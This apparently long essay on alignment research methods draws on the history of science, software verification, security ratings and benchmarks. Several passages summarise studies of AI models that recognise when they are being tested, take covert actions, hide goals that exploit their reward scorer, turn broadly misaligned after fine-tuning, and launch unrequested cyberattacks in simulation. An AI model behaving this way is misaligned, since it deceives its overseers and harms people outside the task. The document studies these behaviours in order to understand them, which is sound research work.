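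Phlogiston is a more useful example for researchers than alchemy. Eighteenth-century chemists used this supposed substance to explain burning, rusting and breathing with one theory. The theory was wrong, but it was definite enough for evidence to contradict it. Metals were supposed to lose phlogiston when they burned, yet they gained weight. Antoine Lavoisier explained the gain by proposing that they took in a part of the air that he named oxygen. Kuhn quotes Francis Bacon's remark that "Truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion", and phlogiston is a good example.

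For alignment, this suggests making claims that an experiment could disprove. "Models rewarded for agreeing with people will also hide their own mistakes" is more useful than "Models may become deceptive", because almost no experimental result would contradict the second claim. A theory is no longer helping when its supporters only adjust it to fit contrary evidence, as some chemists eventually did by proposing that phlogiston had negative weight.

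However, a researcher can't set out to find alignment's equivalent of oxygen. Kuhn notes that historians struggle to say when oxygen was discovered, because chemists had to revise their ideas about familiar substances before they could recognise what they had found.

Adam Shimi, who wrote about research methods for the alignment company Conjecture, has compared alignment with archaeology and other historical sciences. Alignment researchers can't experiment on a system that nobody has built yet, just as archaeologists can't rerun the fall of Rome. *Alignment's phlogiston* objects that archaeologists share a view of how to study their subject, whereas alignment researchers describe themselves as fundamentally confused. That objection matters for comparing how mature the two fields are, but much less for learning how to study something researchers can't experiment on.

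The philosopher Adrian Currie has studied how scientists manage this. According to the HPS Podcast, he found that successful scientists are "a motley, opportunistic bunch" who use many methods to exploit different lines of evidence. *Epistemic Optimism, Speculation, and the Historical Sciences* (Currie, 2019) separates evidence that comes from traces, such as fossils, from other evidence, and discusses how far speculation can help. Philosophers once used the colour of dinosaurs as an example of a fact that nobody could recover, but within a few years palaeontologists had found traces of pigment in fossil feathers.

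Alignment researchers can learn from archaeology to look for several kinds of evidence that would go wrong for different reasons. A researcher who suspects that a model has a hidden goal can examine its behaviour, its internal activity and its training data. But archaeologists study traces of the past, and future AI systems have left none. Today's models are evidence about those systems in the way that living relatives are evidence about an extinct animal. They are informative about the features the two share, and researchers have to argue separately that each feature is shared.

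*No one-size-fit-all epistemic strategy*, also from Conjecture, rejects the search for one method that suits every science. When physicists have to guess the formula behind some data, they usually try a simple, well-behaved one, and they are often right. The formulas behind advanced machine learning or social life may be far more complicated. Physicists succeed partly because their problems are easier, so alignment researchers who imitate physics may wait a long time for an elegant theory.

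### The Wright brothers

Engineers often build things that work before anyone agrees on a theory. In *Developing a technology with safety in mind*, published by The Roots of Progress, Jason Crawford proposes Wilbur and Orville Wright as role models for doing this when mistakes can kill. News that the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal had died after losing control of his machine spurred the brothers to work on flight. They decided to work on control first. Wilbur wrote that the motor problem would be solved quickly once a machine was fully under control, because an engine failure would then mean a slow descent instead of a fall.

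| Date | What the Wrights did | What they learnt |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Flew a small kite with two wings, one above the other | Twisting the wings could control which way the machine tilted |
| 1900–01 | Tried two gliders at Kitty Hawk, often flying them as kites | The wings lifted much less than the brothers had calculated |
| Late 1901 | Tested small model wings in a home-made wind tunnel | They had reliable figures for the lift and drag of different shapes |
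| 1902 | Made hundreds of glides in a new machine | A movable rudder helped to prevent a dangerous spin |
| 1903 | Added an engine and propellers | The machine could take off and fly under its own power |

The shortage of lift shows how they worked when the published theory let them down. Engineers of the time calculated lift as

L = k × S × V² × C

where S is the area of the wing, V is the speed of the air, C depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k is a constant for the pressure of moving air. Since the eighteenth century they had generally used 0.005 for k, with pounds, square feet and miles per hour as the units. The Wrights' own measurements gave about 0.0033, so the usual value overstated lift by about half. Crawford writes that they had to throw out the published tables, which simplifies the story a little. Lilienthal's table of values for C, which they had suspected at first,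 was fairly accurate for the wing he had tested.

On 17 December 1903 the Wright brothers flew 852 feet in almost a minute, according to Commercial UAV News' *Will it take 100 years for uncrewed aviation to achieve the same*. Their first attempt, a few days earlier, had ended in a minor accident. They had taken precautions throughout, such as flying low over soft sand. Even so, Orville later crashed during a demonstration, killing his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge.

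Crawford concludes that the Wright brothers had to learn from experience because no theory was good enough to guide them, and that they couldn't have solved the control problem without building and testing a plane. A reader of his post called this technically true but misleading. The reader argued that the brothers solved most of the problem before they had a powered aircraft, by studying birds, flying kites and testing parts separately, so they needed relatively few dangerous attempts. The reader then asked what the equivalent of a kite or a wind tunnel would be for AI.

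The reply is more useful to alignment researchers than Crawford's version. Both men agree that the Wrights experimented, but the reply also explains how they could do so without dying. They arranged to make most of their mistakes on or near the ground, in tests whose results carried over to the real machine.

A commenter on *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* calls the comparison between the Wrights' approach and AI control "very revisionist". Wilbur's letter shows that the brothers did plan to solve control first. It is harder to show that this strategy explains their success, because they also measured lift better than their rivals and designed unusually good propellers.

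Samuel Langley, their better-funded American rival, is a contrary case. Crawford attributes his failure to trying for power before control, but Langley had also tested on a small scale. His unmanned models flew well in 1896. He then built a much larger version to carry a pilot, which crashed into the Potomac in 1903. Its frame was too weak for its size. Langley's successful small tests had misled him because the forces on an aircraft change with its size.

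### Steam engines

Theory came even later in the history of steam. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a coal mine by 1712. In 1824, Sadi Carnot published his analysis of the most work that heat could produce, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson set out the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. James Watt had greatly improved the engine before any of this theory existed. He noticed how much steam a small model of Newcomen's engine wasted by repeatedly heating and cooling the same cylinder, and he added a separate chamber in which the steam could condense.

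*There is no royal road to alignment* argues that theory has come first in most of the history of science, and that work done without theory is engineering. On this view, building powerful AI is engineering and making it safe is science. Steam power doesn't fit this division very well, because Carnot was trying to explain engines that already existed. Kuhn also observes that technology has often played a vital part in the emergence of new sciences. Although the essay puts theory first, it concludes that there are no shortcuts to empirical work, which is close to the engineers' approach.

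People died because of this order of events. Engineers moved to high-pressure steam in the early nineteenth century, and exploding boilers killed many passengers on American riverboats. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used federal money to find out why boilers exploded. Its investigators experimented on small boilers, measured the strength of heated metal, and ruled out a popular theory that the water turned into explosive hydrogen. Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and a stronger one in 1852 that set pressure limits and required tests. An explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* still killed more than a thousand people in 1865.

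These deaths partly support the case for doing theory first, because engineers were building boilers they did not fully understand. To prevent explosions, they needed to know how iron plates fail, and somebody had to inspect the plates. Thermodynamics was already well established when the *Sultana* exploded, but it mainly explains how much work an engine can get from its fuel. Alignment researchers may likewise get more safety from a modest theory of how one kind of failure happens than from a general theory of intelligence.

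### Where AI models differ from gliders

When the Wrights crashed on soft sand, they had to make some repairs, but they knew at once that something was wrong. Many failures of AI models also do little harm, as long as the model is in a laboratory and can't reach anything important, but they are often much harder to see. A false but convincing answer may look like a success. Crawford's example of an invisible danger is a closer comparison. Early X-ray technicians calibrated their machines with their bare hands because they didn't know that the rays were harmful, and many later had those hands amputated.

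A deeper difference between testing a wing and testing a model is that the model may behave better because it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked which were which. The best model scored 0.83, meaning that it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary one 83% of the time. People scored 0.92, and guessing would score 0.5.

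*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, examined whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. The researchers trained models to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction. In one model, o3, the training reduced covert actions from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But the models also became more likely to mention that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this belief itself made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the laboratory, and researchers have to allow for this in a way the Wrights never did with their wind tunnel results.

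Alignment researchers also have no equivalent of the lift equation, which the Wrights used to calculate the lift of a full-sized wing from tests on a small one. They can repeat an experiment on larger AI models, but if the result changes, they have no accepted formula to explain why. Langley's work shows the risk of relying on small-scale results, since his model aircraft flew in 1896 but the full-sized version crashed twice in 1903.

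### Experimenting on real models

In much of the older debate about methods, researchers assumed that the systems of interest did not exist. *There is no royal road to alignment* describes researchers who couldn't observe the technology they were trying to make safe. That is much less true now that researchers have models that can write software, carry out long tasks and sometimes deceive their users. Researchers can also retrain copies of these models to test an idea. The argument has moved from whether anyone can do experiments to which results will still hold for more capable systems.

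In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then unexpectedly gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including the claim that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. The effect did not appear in a control experiment where the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the code's apparent purpose seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

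This resembles the early days of electricity more than the wind tunnel. The effect is striking, anyone with access to a model can reproduce it, and rival schools all have reason to explain it. It also came from an experiment, and no established theory had predicted it.

Marks and colleagues came closer to a wind tunnel in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model at Anthropic to pursue a hidden goal, which was to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Four teams who didn't know the goal then investigated the model. Three found it, using the model's behaviour, its internal activity and its training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and failed. Because the researchers knew the goal, they could measure how well the teams' methods worked before anyone relied on them. However, a goal that a model picked up by accident might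 be harder to find than one they had planted.

Researchers can also turn some conceptual disputes into measurements. Theorists have long worried about a capable system that steadily pursues the wrong goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele and colleagues tested whether models fail in this way or less coherently. They gave models the same tasks repeatedly and separated errors that were consistent from errors that varied between attempts. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their errors that varied. This is some evidence against the steady pursuit of a wrong goal in current models on those tasks. A theorist can reasonably reply that future training may make models more consistent, and later experiments can check that prediction.

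### Choosing how to work

Doing theory first makes most sense when the failure researchers want to prevent is too dangerous to produce even once, or when nobody knows what an experiment would be measuring. A clear definition of deception, for example, could save researchers years of tests that only detect ordinary mistakes. But it is hard to tell whether a theory is any good before someone uses it. *A compositional philosophy of science for agent foundations* jokes that the way to find out whether a field's intuitions are right is to "spend 3 years confused until it clicks". Theoretical work is going wrong if the people doing it can't name an observation that would change their minds, or if nobody outside their group ever finds a use for the results.

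Researchers may also run out of time. Leo Aschenbrenner, in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, compares trying to understand how neural networks work inside to doing particle physics to make a nuclear reactor safe two hours before it starts. The comparison is unfair to research that has already helped investigators find a planted goal, as in the audit by Marks and colleagues. But if powerful systems arrive in a few years, it fits any theory that would take decades to finish.

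Small experiments give quick answers and often turn up things nobody thought to look for. They suit most new researchers, who can learn from a failed experiment within weeks. But they are a poor guide if the results don't carry over to other settings, as Langley discovered. Warning signs include effects that vanish in a slightly different model and improvements that appear only when a model can detect that it is being tested. Another is that researchers keep raising scores on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that they adopted because they had no shared theory of what to measure.

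A funder or a large laboratory can support several programmes at once. In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, Shimi (2022) would not bet on any existing alignment proposal but thinks the field is making progress, because research often builds on ideas that look unpromising. Copernicus's astronomy did not at first predict observations as well as the system it replaced, so a funder who backed only the most accurate astronomy would have rejected it. Chemists worked out basic molecular formulas by combining several approaches.

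Supporting many research programmes is probably best for the field as a whole, with most of the effort going into experiments, now that there are capable models to study, and with theorists working out when the results will generalize. Variety isn't enough by itself. The electricians before Franklin had plenty of it, but they also read one another's work and eventually had a common puzzle to solve. This approach is failing if each programme chooses its own problems and judges its own success, or if the funder can't say what result would make it stop funding one of them.

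## What early computing teaches about proofs, ratings and benchmarks

A company about to release an AI model has to decide what evidence would show that the model is safe. Programmers faced a similar question from the 1960s, when their programs became too long for anyone to check by eye. Some tried to prove mathematically that programs worked. The US government graded the security of computer systems, and AI researchers began comparing their programs on shared benchmarks. All three approaches now have supporters in AI safety.

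### A proof about a sorting program

Program verification means proving that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. The British computer scientist Tony Hoare published one of the first methods in a 1969 paper. Tušil's *A few notes on Tony Hoare's 1969 paper* quotes the paper's opening claim that people can, in principle, deduce everything a program will do from its text.

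A good small example comes from Communications of the ACM's *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), a set of readers' letters in a leading computing journal. One letter includes a program that sorts a list of 100 numbers:

1. Start at position 1 and compare the number there with the next one.
2. If the two are in order, move forward one place.
3. If they are not, swap them and move back one place (or forward, if the program is at position 1).
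4. Repeat the comparison at each new position, and stop on reaching position 100.

Suppose the specification requires the list to end up in ascending order. The proof rests on an assertion, which Hoare, in *Assertions*, defines as a formula placed at a point in the program where it will always be true. Here the assertion is that, before every comparison, all the numbers up to the current position are in order. It stays true when the program moves forward because the program has just checked the next number. After a swap, the program steps back behind the numbers it has moved, so the assertion still holds. When the program reaches position 100, the whole list must be in order.

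It remains to show that the program ever gets there, since it keeps moving backwards. Let I be the current position and let U be the number of pairs in the list, neighbours or not, that are in the wrong order. The letter-writer's solution was to follow the quantity

2U − I + 99

A step forward without a swap lowers this quantity by 1. A swap followed by a step back also lowers it by 1, because U and I both fall by 1. A swap at position 1 lowers it by 3. The quantity is a whole number that can't go below zero while the program is comparing numbers, so the program must eventually stop.

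This proof covers every possible list of 100 numbers, which no amount of testing could do. It assumes that the computer stores and compares numbers correctly, and that the compiler correctly translates the program into machine instructions. It also depends on the specification, which is incomplete. A program that replaced all 100 numbers with zeros would meet it, since a list of zeros is never out of order. Somebody has to notice that the specification should also require the list to contain the same numbers as before, because the proof doesn't reveal the omission.

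### The quarrel of 1979

The letters were responses to *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979), which argued that verification could never do for programs what proof does for mathematics. Mathematicians trust a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, restated it in their own terms, used it in other work and failed to find a mistake. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and eleven years passed before Percy Heawood found the flaw. De Millo and colleagues thought nobody would ever check a program's proof this carefully, because such proofs are long and dull. They imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines that no one will read.

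They also thought that real software was quite unlike the small examples in verification research. The French national railway's payroll involved more than 3,000 pay rates, and the specifications of working systems changed daily or even hourly. Altering one line could wreck a program, so they saw no reason to expect that a proof would survive the change, or that proofs of the parts would add up to a proof of the whole. Users begin with an informal idea of what they want, so the step from that idea to a formal specification has to be informal too.

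The last worry De Millo and colleagues raised was overconfidence. In what they called the Titanic effect, people who believe a system can't fail tend to remove its safeguards, so it fails badly when it does fail. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, made no special provision for errors in running programs because they expected people to verify every program first.

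Many of the letter writers were delighted, but Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist at SRI International, was not. He compared programmers who relied on tests to geometers before Euclid, who could only test a theorem on a few diagrams. He wanted the journal's publisher to require a convincing argument that each program it printed was correct, though the argument could be as informal as those mathematicians accept from one another.

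The researcher who had proved the sorting program correct answered the objections. He argued that a program with n subroutines (self-contained parts of a program) needs n + 1 proofs, one for each subroutine and one for the main program, so a programmer who changes one subroutine can keep most of the old proof. To the objection that nobody reads such proofs, he replied that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either, and people trust compilers. De Millo and colleagues had joked that anyone who ran into the hall to announce a verification would become an outcast. He replied that he had been a mile down the interstate when he realised why the sorting program stops, and had rushed back to tell a colleague.

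But he largely agreed with his opponents about specifications. People can prove that a program meets its specification, but they can't prove that the specification is what users want, and he thought mistakes in specifications were usually more common than mistakes in meeting them. Richard Hill, who had ten years' experience with statistical software, thought they were also more expensive. He cited a survey of 69 organisations in which staff spent only 17% of maintenance time on emergency fixes and routine debugging, and 40% on improvements users had asked for.

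Forty years later, Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, reported that the Harvard computer scientist Harry Lewis was putting the paper into an anthology of classics, and that a colleague of Lewis had called it a polemical overreach. The charge is fair to the paper's predictions, because De Millo and colleagues wrongly claimed that an automatic verifier would never accept a real program. But their argument about specifications has held up, and it is the part of the paper that matters most for AI.

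### Reliability without proof

In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) tried to explain why software had become much more reliable than people had feared, although programmers had proved very little of it correct. Crude estimates suggested that professional programs reached customers with one to ten errors per thousand lines, yet telephone exchanges ran continuously on tens of millions of lines. Hoare gave most of the credit to ordinary engineering. Managers made designers defend their work to colleagues before a project could continue, testers tried hard to make programs fail, and companies kept correcting products already in use. He thought research on proof had helped indirectly, by giving programmers better concepts for reasoning about their designs.

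Hoare's account of testing applies well to AI. A test can reveal an error but can't show that there are no others. He answered that a good test examines the methods that produced the program. A factory that finds a faulty part looks for the cause in the production line as well as replacing the part. Similarly, when a model helps a tester plan a crime, its developer can train it to refuse that request or find out why the earlier training failed to prevent it. Training a refusal is quicker, but the developer learns little from it about similar requests that nobody has tried.

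Many programmers simply fixed each error as they found it, and Hoare had to explain why this worked so well. He suggested that some errors appear almost at once and others hardly ever, so people can live comfortably with a program once the frequent errors are fixed. This is less reassuring for AI developers, because people who want to misuse a model look for the failures that ordinary users never meet.

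Hoare also cited the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's count of deaths, summarising it as several thousand deaths from dependence on computers, of which software errors explained only ten or so. Both figures look wrong. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie gives a worldwide total of no more than about 2,000. Ten is too low because his cases include the 1991 missile attack at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, which killed 28 American soldiers after an error in a Patriot battery's timing software.

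The pattern still holds after these corrections. MacKenzie found that problems in how people and computers worked together had killed far more people than software errors or physical faults. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, apparently because the airliner's autopilot was following the compass and not the inertial navigation system. Proving the autopilot's software correct would not have helped. Even the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that supporters of verification often mention, is a mixed case. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, counted six known massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, but considered the software error only one contributing factor. They also blamed poor handling of incident reports and too much faith in the machine.

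MacKenzie's total doesn't show that unproved software is safe. He had no figures for how much people used each kind of system, and he relied heavily on reports that computer scientists had collected informally. He also suggested, plausibly, that the numbers were low because designers distrusted computers. They hesitated to let computers control dangerous equipment, and when they did, they added mechanical interlocks and backup systems. If the good safety record had led designers to trust computers, they might have dropped these precautions and made the record worse.

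AI developers can copy that distrust by giving a model only as much access as they would give a program they expected to fail. Surfing Complexity's *How did software get so reliable without proof?* (2020) points out that operators also keep complicated systems running, although Hoare mentions them only as a source of error. A company that replaces its operators with AI agents loses that protection and adds a new source of failure.

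### Verified software and provably safe AI

In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Klein and colleagues reported a proof that the code of a small kernel, about 8,700 lines long, met its specification. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what other programs may do. De Millo and colleagues had thought such a proof impossible. The work took around 20 person-years, including time spent on tools, and the proof ran to about 200,000 lines. A proof-checking program verified every step, so nobody needed to read the whole proof.

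The result was useful in practice. In a later project for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, professional attackers started with control of one compartment of an unmanned helicopter's computer but couldn't get out of it to interfere with the flight, because seL4 kept the compartments apart. But the original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some hand-written machine code were correct. Verified systems tend to go wrong when assumptions like these are false. Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three other verified systems and found 16 bugs, which came from mistaken assumptions about the specifications, the tools or the surrounding software.

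Some researchers hope to extend this kind of guarantee to AI. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that computers should run a powerful AI system only with a proof that the system meets agreed safety requirements. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) divides the task into three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that shows how far the system's behaviour satisfies the specification in that model.

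The comparison with seL4 clearly holds in one respect, which is that a proof can be very hard to find and still easy for a machine to check. People could therefore rely on a proof from an AI system they don't trust. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved several problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs that a computer could check. The labour that made verification so expensive may therefore soon cost much less.

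The most important difference between a conventional program and a learned model is that the model has no written specification. Hoare's 1969 claim that a program's behavior can in principle be deduced from its text still holds in a sense, because a model's weights and input determine what it computes. But nobody wrote the weights to carry out a stated plan. A programmer can specify that a sorting program must return the same numbers in ascending order, whereas nobody has a formula for helping a user without harming anyone else. A developer who writes down a simpler requirement may get a model that meets it without doing what the developer wanted, just as a program that returns only zeros meets a requirement for ascending order.

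People can write specifications for narrow tasks. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) proved properties of small neural networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 neurons, and aviation engineers could say which advice was right in particular encounters. Frontier models are many millions of times larger, but size may be an easier problem than writing specifications for broader tasks, since better tools could help with size.

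Critics add that a proof is about symbols and applies to the real world only through a model of it. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that anyone could build a good enough model for the threats that matter most. To prove that a new DNA sequence was harmless, for example, researchers would need to predict its effects on the human body in far more detail than biologists can manage. The researcher behind the 1979 sorting proof responded to objections of this kind by comparing proofs to bridge engineering. He wrote that after the Tacoma Narrows Bridge fell down, engineers began to calculate whether bridges would stand, and nobody claimed that the calculations were perfect. This is a good reply for bridges, because people understand the forces involved, but a poor one for an AI system that might persuade or deceive people, because no one has equations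 for persuasion or deception.

Proof is therefore most promising for the software around a model. Engineers can write down a requirement such as "no program in this compartment can send data to the internet", and seL4 shows that they can prove software meets requirements of this kind. Such a proof would limit the harm from a model even if nobody can specify the model's own behaviour. The effort is going wrong if a company announces a proof without publishing the specification and assumptions behind it, or removes other safeguards because it has a proof.

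### The Orange Book

The US Department of Defense wanted people with different security clearances to share computers, and it needed to know which systems it could trust to keep their data apart. In 1983 its Computer Security Center published a set of criteria known as the Orange Book, after the colour of its cover. Companies submitted their products, and government evaluators placed each one in one of seven classes.

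| Class | What it added |
|---|---|
| D | Nothing: the system had failed to reach a higher class |
| C1 | Users log in and decide who may see their files |
| C2 | The system records what each user does |
| B1 | The system labels data by secrecy and enforces the labels |
| B2 | The maker supplies a mathematical model of the security rules and looks for hidden routes by which data could leak |
| B3 | The part that enforces security is small enough to test and analyse thoroughly |
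| A1 | The maker writes a formal specification of the design and shows that it obeys the model |

An A1 system could do no more than a B3 system, but its maker had to provide better evidence that it was secure. The maker still had to show only informally that the finished code matched the formal design. Few companies tried for an A1 rating, and Honeywell earned the first in 1984, for a system called SCOMP.

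Steven Lipner, who led an attempt by Digital Equipment Corporation to build an A1 system, writes in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015) that evaluations took years, and that vendors had often moved on to a newer product by the time they were finished. Government agencies said they wanted rated systems but kept buying unrated ones with more attractive features, so makers of highly secure products couldn't recover their costs. Digital cancelled its project in 1990 because it expected too few sales, even though customers were already trying out the system.

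Lower ratings also lagged behind new products. Microsoft began selling Windows NT 4.0 in 1996 and received a C2 rating for it in late 1999, shortly before Windows 2000 went on sale. An earlier version of Windows NT had earned its C2 rating without a network connection, though most customers used it with one. The evaluators created a scheme for carrying a rating over to new versions, but the top classes still had too few buyers to survive.

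Logins and activity records became normal in commercial systems, but the grades were much less effective at getting companies to produce strong evidence of security, which was the purpose of the higher classes. The usual lesson, that official grades push makers towards safer products, is therefore about half right.

Outside evaluators of AI models already have the same timing problem. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 for deceptive behaviour and advised against releasing it, as Anthropic disclosed in its report on the model. Anthropic continued training and released a later version. This was a success for outside testing, but Apollo's verdict applied to a version that the public never used.

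By 2026 some evaluators had closer access. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on outside targets, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for evaluators to work inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to this. Evaluators who follow a model through its training might avoid the Orange Book's delays, but they could also become too friendly with the company.

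Orange Book evaluators had one great advantage over people rating AI models: they knew what they were checking, because the rule that someone without clearance must not read a secret file is clear enough to state mathematically. People haven't agreed what share of test runs a model would have to fail to be too dangerous to release, or how a result in one simulation should count towards an overall grade. Until they do, an AI rating could show how carefully a developer had tested and contained its model, but it would be a much poorer guide to whether the model was safe.

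A government that wants ratings anyway should first decide whether it will buy or allow unrated models, because the Orange Book failed partly because too few customers bought rated systems. It should worry if its own agencies keep asking for exemptions, or if evaluators test a model without the tools and internet access that its users will give it.

### How benchmarks changed AI research

Benchmarks avoid the delays of official ratings, since anyone can run one in hours. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) examined how benchmarks became so central to AI. They followed the field from the 1950s to 2021 using archives, computational analysis, and interviews with researchers, officials and technology executives.

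They found that AI worked much like other basic sciences for its first three decades. Researchers chose their own questions, judged results through peer review and theoretical argument, and split into hostile camps with different ideas of what a thinking machine would be. The US government funded the work generously with little supervision until the results disappointed it, and in the 1980s funders cut back.

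Officials then pushed the field towards tasks with military or commercial value, and towards scores that anyone could compare. In speech recognition, for example, rival teams transcribed the same recordings, and a government laboratory counted their mistakes. Researchers could now agree that one program had beaten another without first agreeing on what intelligence was. Newcomers could contribute quickly, and funders could see what their money was producing.

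Koch and Peterson call the eventual result a monoculture. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, took over after 2012. They attribute this mainly to bigger datasets and faster chips rather than any major intellectual advance. Technology companies paid for both and gradually replaced the government as the main outside influence on research. Other approaches lost ground, including some that might have produced systems that were easier to understand or used less electricity. The benchmarks mostly rewarded accurate predictions, so researchers had little reason to pursue those qualities.

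There is good evidence that AI research became both faster and more uniform, but it is harder to know how much of this the benchmarks caused. Deep learning might have succeeded under any system of evaluation once computing became cheap, and there is no second field of AI without benchmarks to compare. Still, alignment researchers could try something that AI researchers did and Kuhn's electricians never tried, which is to agree on a score first and leave the theory for later.

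Benchmarks are tempting for a field that is short of agreement, and a good one for detecting deception would probably attract talented people to the problem. But everyone might start improving the score before anyone knew whether it measured deception. Hoare saw that programmers who were short of time might adapt a program to pass its tests and neglect the rest of its specification. He recommended writing many more tests than anyone could run and choosing some at random at the last minute. AI developers can do something similar by keeping test questions secret and replacing them often.

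Keeping a benchmark's questions secret doesn't help if the questions are bad. Developers had been comparing their models on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of software-repair problems, but in February 2026 OpenAI stopped treating it as a measure of coding ability. The company had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Models had also seen some of the problems in training.

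Programming is an easy case, because people can run a repaired program and see whether it works. A benchmark for safe behaviour has to stand in for a specification that doesn't exist, and its mistakes are harder to notice. High scores can also mislead. A model that gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts scores 99.9%, but it gives about a thousand such answers per million similar requests. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that the 0.1% is what matters for safety, and that no finite set of tests can cover everything a general-purpose model might encounter.

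Benchmarks are still the best of the three methods for tracking change, such as whether a new version of a model deceives testers more often than the old one, but they are a bad basis for declaring a model safe. Researchers should be suspicious when scores rise quickly but outsiders who use the model notice no difference.

### Checking one another's work

Navaie proposes making safety claims auditable, so that outsiders can inspect the evidence and dispute it, instead of trying to certify models as safe. As a pilot for a larger study, he checked ten alignment papers for signs of good practice. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Ten papers is a very small sample, and Navaie judged them all himself, but by his margin of error the true share of papers citing such checks is at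 most about 28%.

De Millo and colleagues thought that mathematicians' mistakes came to light because other mathematicians had reasons to read and reuse a proof, and that proofs about programs lacked such readers. Proof-checking software later made readers less necessary for programs. It can't do the same for claims about AI models, because there is no specification to check them against, so alignment researchers still need readers who have reasons to examine and reuse their work.

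Funders can pay for replications, and journals can ask for enough detail to make them possible. A developer can give outsiders access to the same model it sells and let them publish what they find. Audits can still fail when companies produce large amounts of documentation and nobody tries to prove it wrong. A funder can test for this by asking when an outside check last made a developer withdraw a claim or delay a release.

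## Estimating the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened

A developer whose evidence passes outside checks still has to decide whether the remaining risk is small enough, and officials usually want that risk as a number. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash by counting earlier crashes. Nobody can do this for a disaster that has never happened, so people calculate the chance from theory, estimate it from smaller failures that have happened, or ask experts.

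### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

When physicists met at Berkeley in 1942 to work on the theory of an atomic bomb, Edward Teller asked whether the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, which would heat more air and cause more fusion, perhaps until the whole atmosphere had burned. *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) prints a 1991 interview in which the physicist Hans Bethe recalled that Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

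Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote out the full argument in a Los Alamos report, LA-602, in August 1946, a year after the first test. They reasoned that the reaction could spread only if burning air gained heat faster than it lost it.

1. For the gain, they needed to know how often colliding nitrogen nuclei fuse, which nobody had measured. They assumed that the nuclei fused every time they touched, and that each fusion released as much energy as the most powerful likely reaction.
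2. For the loss, they calculated how fast hot electrons give off radiation. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes.
3. They divided the loss by the gain. If the answer is above 1, the reaction dies out.

The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan reprints, puts the lowest value of this ratio at about 1.6, meaning that even at the most dangerous temperature, air would lose more energy than it gained. That temperature was many tens of billions of degrees, far hotter than any bomb the physicists had in mind could make the air.

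Konopinski and his colleagues still found 1.6 uncomfortably low. They recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked another group to redo the calculation from first principles, and the group reached essentially the same conclusion.

The argument is convincing mainly because the physicists resolved the biggest uncertainties by assuming whatever made disaster more likely. They could do this without knowing how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, because nuclei can't fuse more often than they collide.

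### Compton's three in a million

LA-602 contains a ratio but no probability. The famous probability comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had talked to Compton. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist, repeated the figure in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1975. Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability, and that ignition was "simply impossible".

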